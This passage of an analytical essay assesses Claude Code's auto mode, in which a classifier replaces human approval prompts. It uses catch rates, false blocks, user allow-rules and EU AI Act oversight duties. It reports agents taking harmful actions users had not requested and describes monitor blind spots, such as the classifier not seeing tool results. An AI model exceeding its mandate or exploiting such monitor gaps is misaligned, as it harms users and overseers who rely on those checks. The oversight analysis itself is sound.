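Users who had already chosen a different default keep it, and companies can turn auto mode off. Organisations that have configured Claude Code for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

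### The same commands, judged twice

The best evidence comes from the experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command and 13.6% refused it. The classifier judged the same commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89%, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Its block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

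| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 16 if they had refused at their overall rate. Commands that get past the classifier therefore seem to be harder for people to catch too. On this evidence, asking a typical user to click through every prompt as a second check would be a poor use of their time.

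But the commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic chose them. An earlier test in March used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, and with so few actions the true rate could be between roughly 10% and 30%. Anthropic has changed the classifier since, so it may miss fewer now.

The March test also measured mistaken blocks, which Anthropic does not report for the experiment with testers. The classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and a slower review of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4%. A clerk with two hundred requests a day would face 17 mistaken blocks with the filter alone and about one with both stages. However, the second stage also let through some of the harmful actions that the filter had caught. The filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of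 the real harmful actions.

### Comparisons between different users

Anthropic's other results compare people who used auto mode with people who didn't, so they may reflect differences between the users or their work.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. People had to opt in to auto mode at that time, so those who used it may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, where mistakes do more damage. A model graded the sessions, and it may have missed the same problems as the classifier.

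The percentages also leave out how often sessions were flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 in auto mode. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse. If the same number of sessions were flagged in each mode, auto mode would look much better.

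Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Teams that adopted it early may already have been more productive or had more work suited to an agent. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, someone has to review the extra code, and reviewers were already falling behind at the companies Faros studied. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports for Anthropic that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This shows that auto mode interrupts people less, as intended, but not that they finish more good work.

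A company could get a better answer by turning auto mode on for a random half of its teams, then comparing the two halves on the harm done and the changes still in use a month later.

### Users had already removed the prompts

Many people had stopped relying on approval prompts before Anthropic replaced them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

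Some of these rules removed far more friction than they appeared to. A user tired of approving small Python scripts might allow every command that starts with "python". But a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, so the rule allows almost anything. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules with much the same effect. Together that is nearly half of all users if the percentages cover everyone, or about a quarter if they cover only the people who had written rules.

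Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, which restores a check that the users who set them had removed. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular set of tests to run, stay in force.

The prompts therefore protected fewer people than the experiment suggests. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and people in the rest catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the overall catch rate is about 10%. The real figure could differ, since some people turn off the prompts only in isolated environments where little can go wrong.

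### Which reviewer should the classifier have to beat?

Auto mode is clearly safer than no review at all, and it is much better than typical review at stopping obviously dangerous commands. But when Anthropic launched it in March, the company wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for people who approve each action carefully.

Nobody has measured how large that regression is. Anthropic collected its 52 harmful actions partly from cases where an employee had refused them, so the set over-represents errors that people notice. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many harmful actions a careful reviewer would miss.

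The experiment with testers offers a little reassurance. The average of 13.6% could mean that everyone is equally inattentive, or that one person in seven reads everything and the others read nothing. The results fit either explanation because each tester saw only one dangerous command. But the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, so even if a group of them were careful readers, replacing them with the classifier would have let through few of the commands they caught. The same may not hold for harmful actions that look reasonable.

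The default matters most for those careful readers. Auto mode helps people who had turned off every check, but a careful reviewer who never changes the settings loses her prompts. She can easily turn them back on if she realises that she should.

### What is left for people to judge

Only the user can settle questions about what she wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A short question to the user would have prevented that mistake, but better knowledge of computers would not have.

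People also decide what is acceptable. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving car company, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each of Claude's reviews of a colleague's work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stops Claude from sending messages and emails without his approval. Neither is mainly worried about a destructive command. A tactless email to a supplier might damage the wholesaler's good relationship with them without breaking any security rule.

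An automated check can also miss the same problems as the agent. Claude Code's classifier is normally another Claude model, so both may misinterpret an instruction in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents them from passing on the agent's mistakes, but two similar models can still make the same mistake separately. A person working from other evidence is a more independent check.

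A classifier of this design would probably fail to catch the fraud in the wholesaler's case, because it would not receive the forged email or the signed contract, which are results of tool calls. It would receive the clerk's instruction to pay all matching invoices and the agent's request to pay €14,200 to a known supplier. Simply comparing the account number with the one in the contract would still catch the error.

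Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, switches out of auto mode when Claude is working on live systems and verifies each action himself. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. A person can reasonably take responsibility for a thousand actions she never saw if she chose the limits, knew the error rate and could stop the agent. It is harder to see how she could if a software update changed the default without her noticing.

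### Fewer, larger decisions

Handing routine requests to software could improve human review of the rest. If the clerk has two hours to review two hundred payments, she has 36 seconds for each. If software clears 190 of them, she has 12 minutes for each of the other ten, which is enough to read the correspondence and call a supplier. People reject plans more often than single actions, which is weak evidence that they use the extra time when they have it.

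The benefit depends on the software sending her the right ten. Suppose she used to catch 60% of all errors and now catches 90% of those she sees. If the software sends her 80% of the wrong payments, the company catches 72% of errors. If it sends her only half, the company catches 45%. The company breaks even if the software sends her two thirds. She should therefore also review a random sample of the payments the software cleared, to estimate how many errors it lets through.

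People may also use the attention they save to run more agents. The engineer at Nuro usually has three or four sessions running in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. One agent he started at 10pm worked until 5am and produced three pull requests. He makes fewer decisions per agent, but he runs more agents, and each decision comes after more work, when a hidden defect is easy to miss.

Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is sensible, provided there are few enough actions for someone to read. At the wholesaler, a person would review changes to bank details, payments above a high limit and messages that commit the company to something, while software would check the ordinary payments.

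### What the EU's AI Act requires

For some uses of AI, companies in the European Union won't be allowed to leave oversight to software. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much by itself, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence,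 training and authority.

None of this requires a person to approve every action. An automated check could flag suspicious cases, but it could not be the only overseer, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons".

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification matters because two officers looking at the same suggested match could easily fall into primed checks, as the Sydney nurses did.

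These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

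An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, and neither are most uses of a coding agent. An agent that the wholesaler used to rank job applicants probably would be.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The requirement then makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and the person overseeing it takes the blame for faults that began with the agency or the developer. Green would require agencies to show in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say.

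The catch rates in experiments with AI agents support the first part of this argument. But removing the reviewer would not repair a flawed system, and could leave nobody able to stop it. The AI Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, which a provider can't lawfully neglect just because a human oversees the system. And oversight doesn't always fail. The fuller approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment helped people catch more unsafe requests, which is a reason to test and improve oversight before giving up on it.

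Green's concern remains serious when an organisation adopts a system because a person will review its output. Suppose the wholesaler accepted its agent because it believed the clerk would catch 60% of errors. With two hundred payments a day and an expected loss of €10 on each before review, it would expect to lose €800 a day. If she actually catches 5%, the expected loss is €1,900. If the company would have rejected the agent at that figure, it accepted the agent only because it overestimated the clerk. It can make the same mistake with an automated check if it assumes that a check that catches 89% of dangerous shell commands will also catch 89% of wrong payments.
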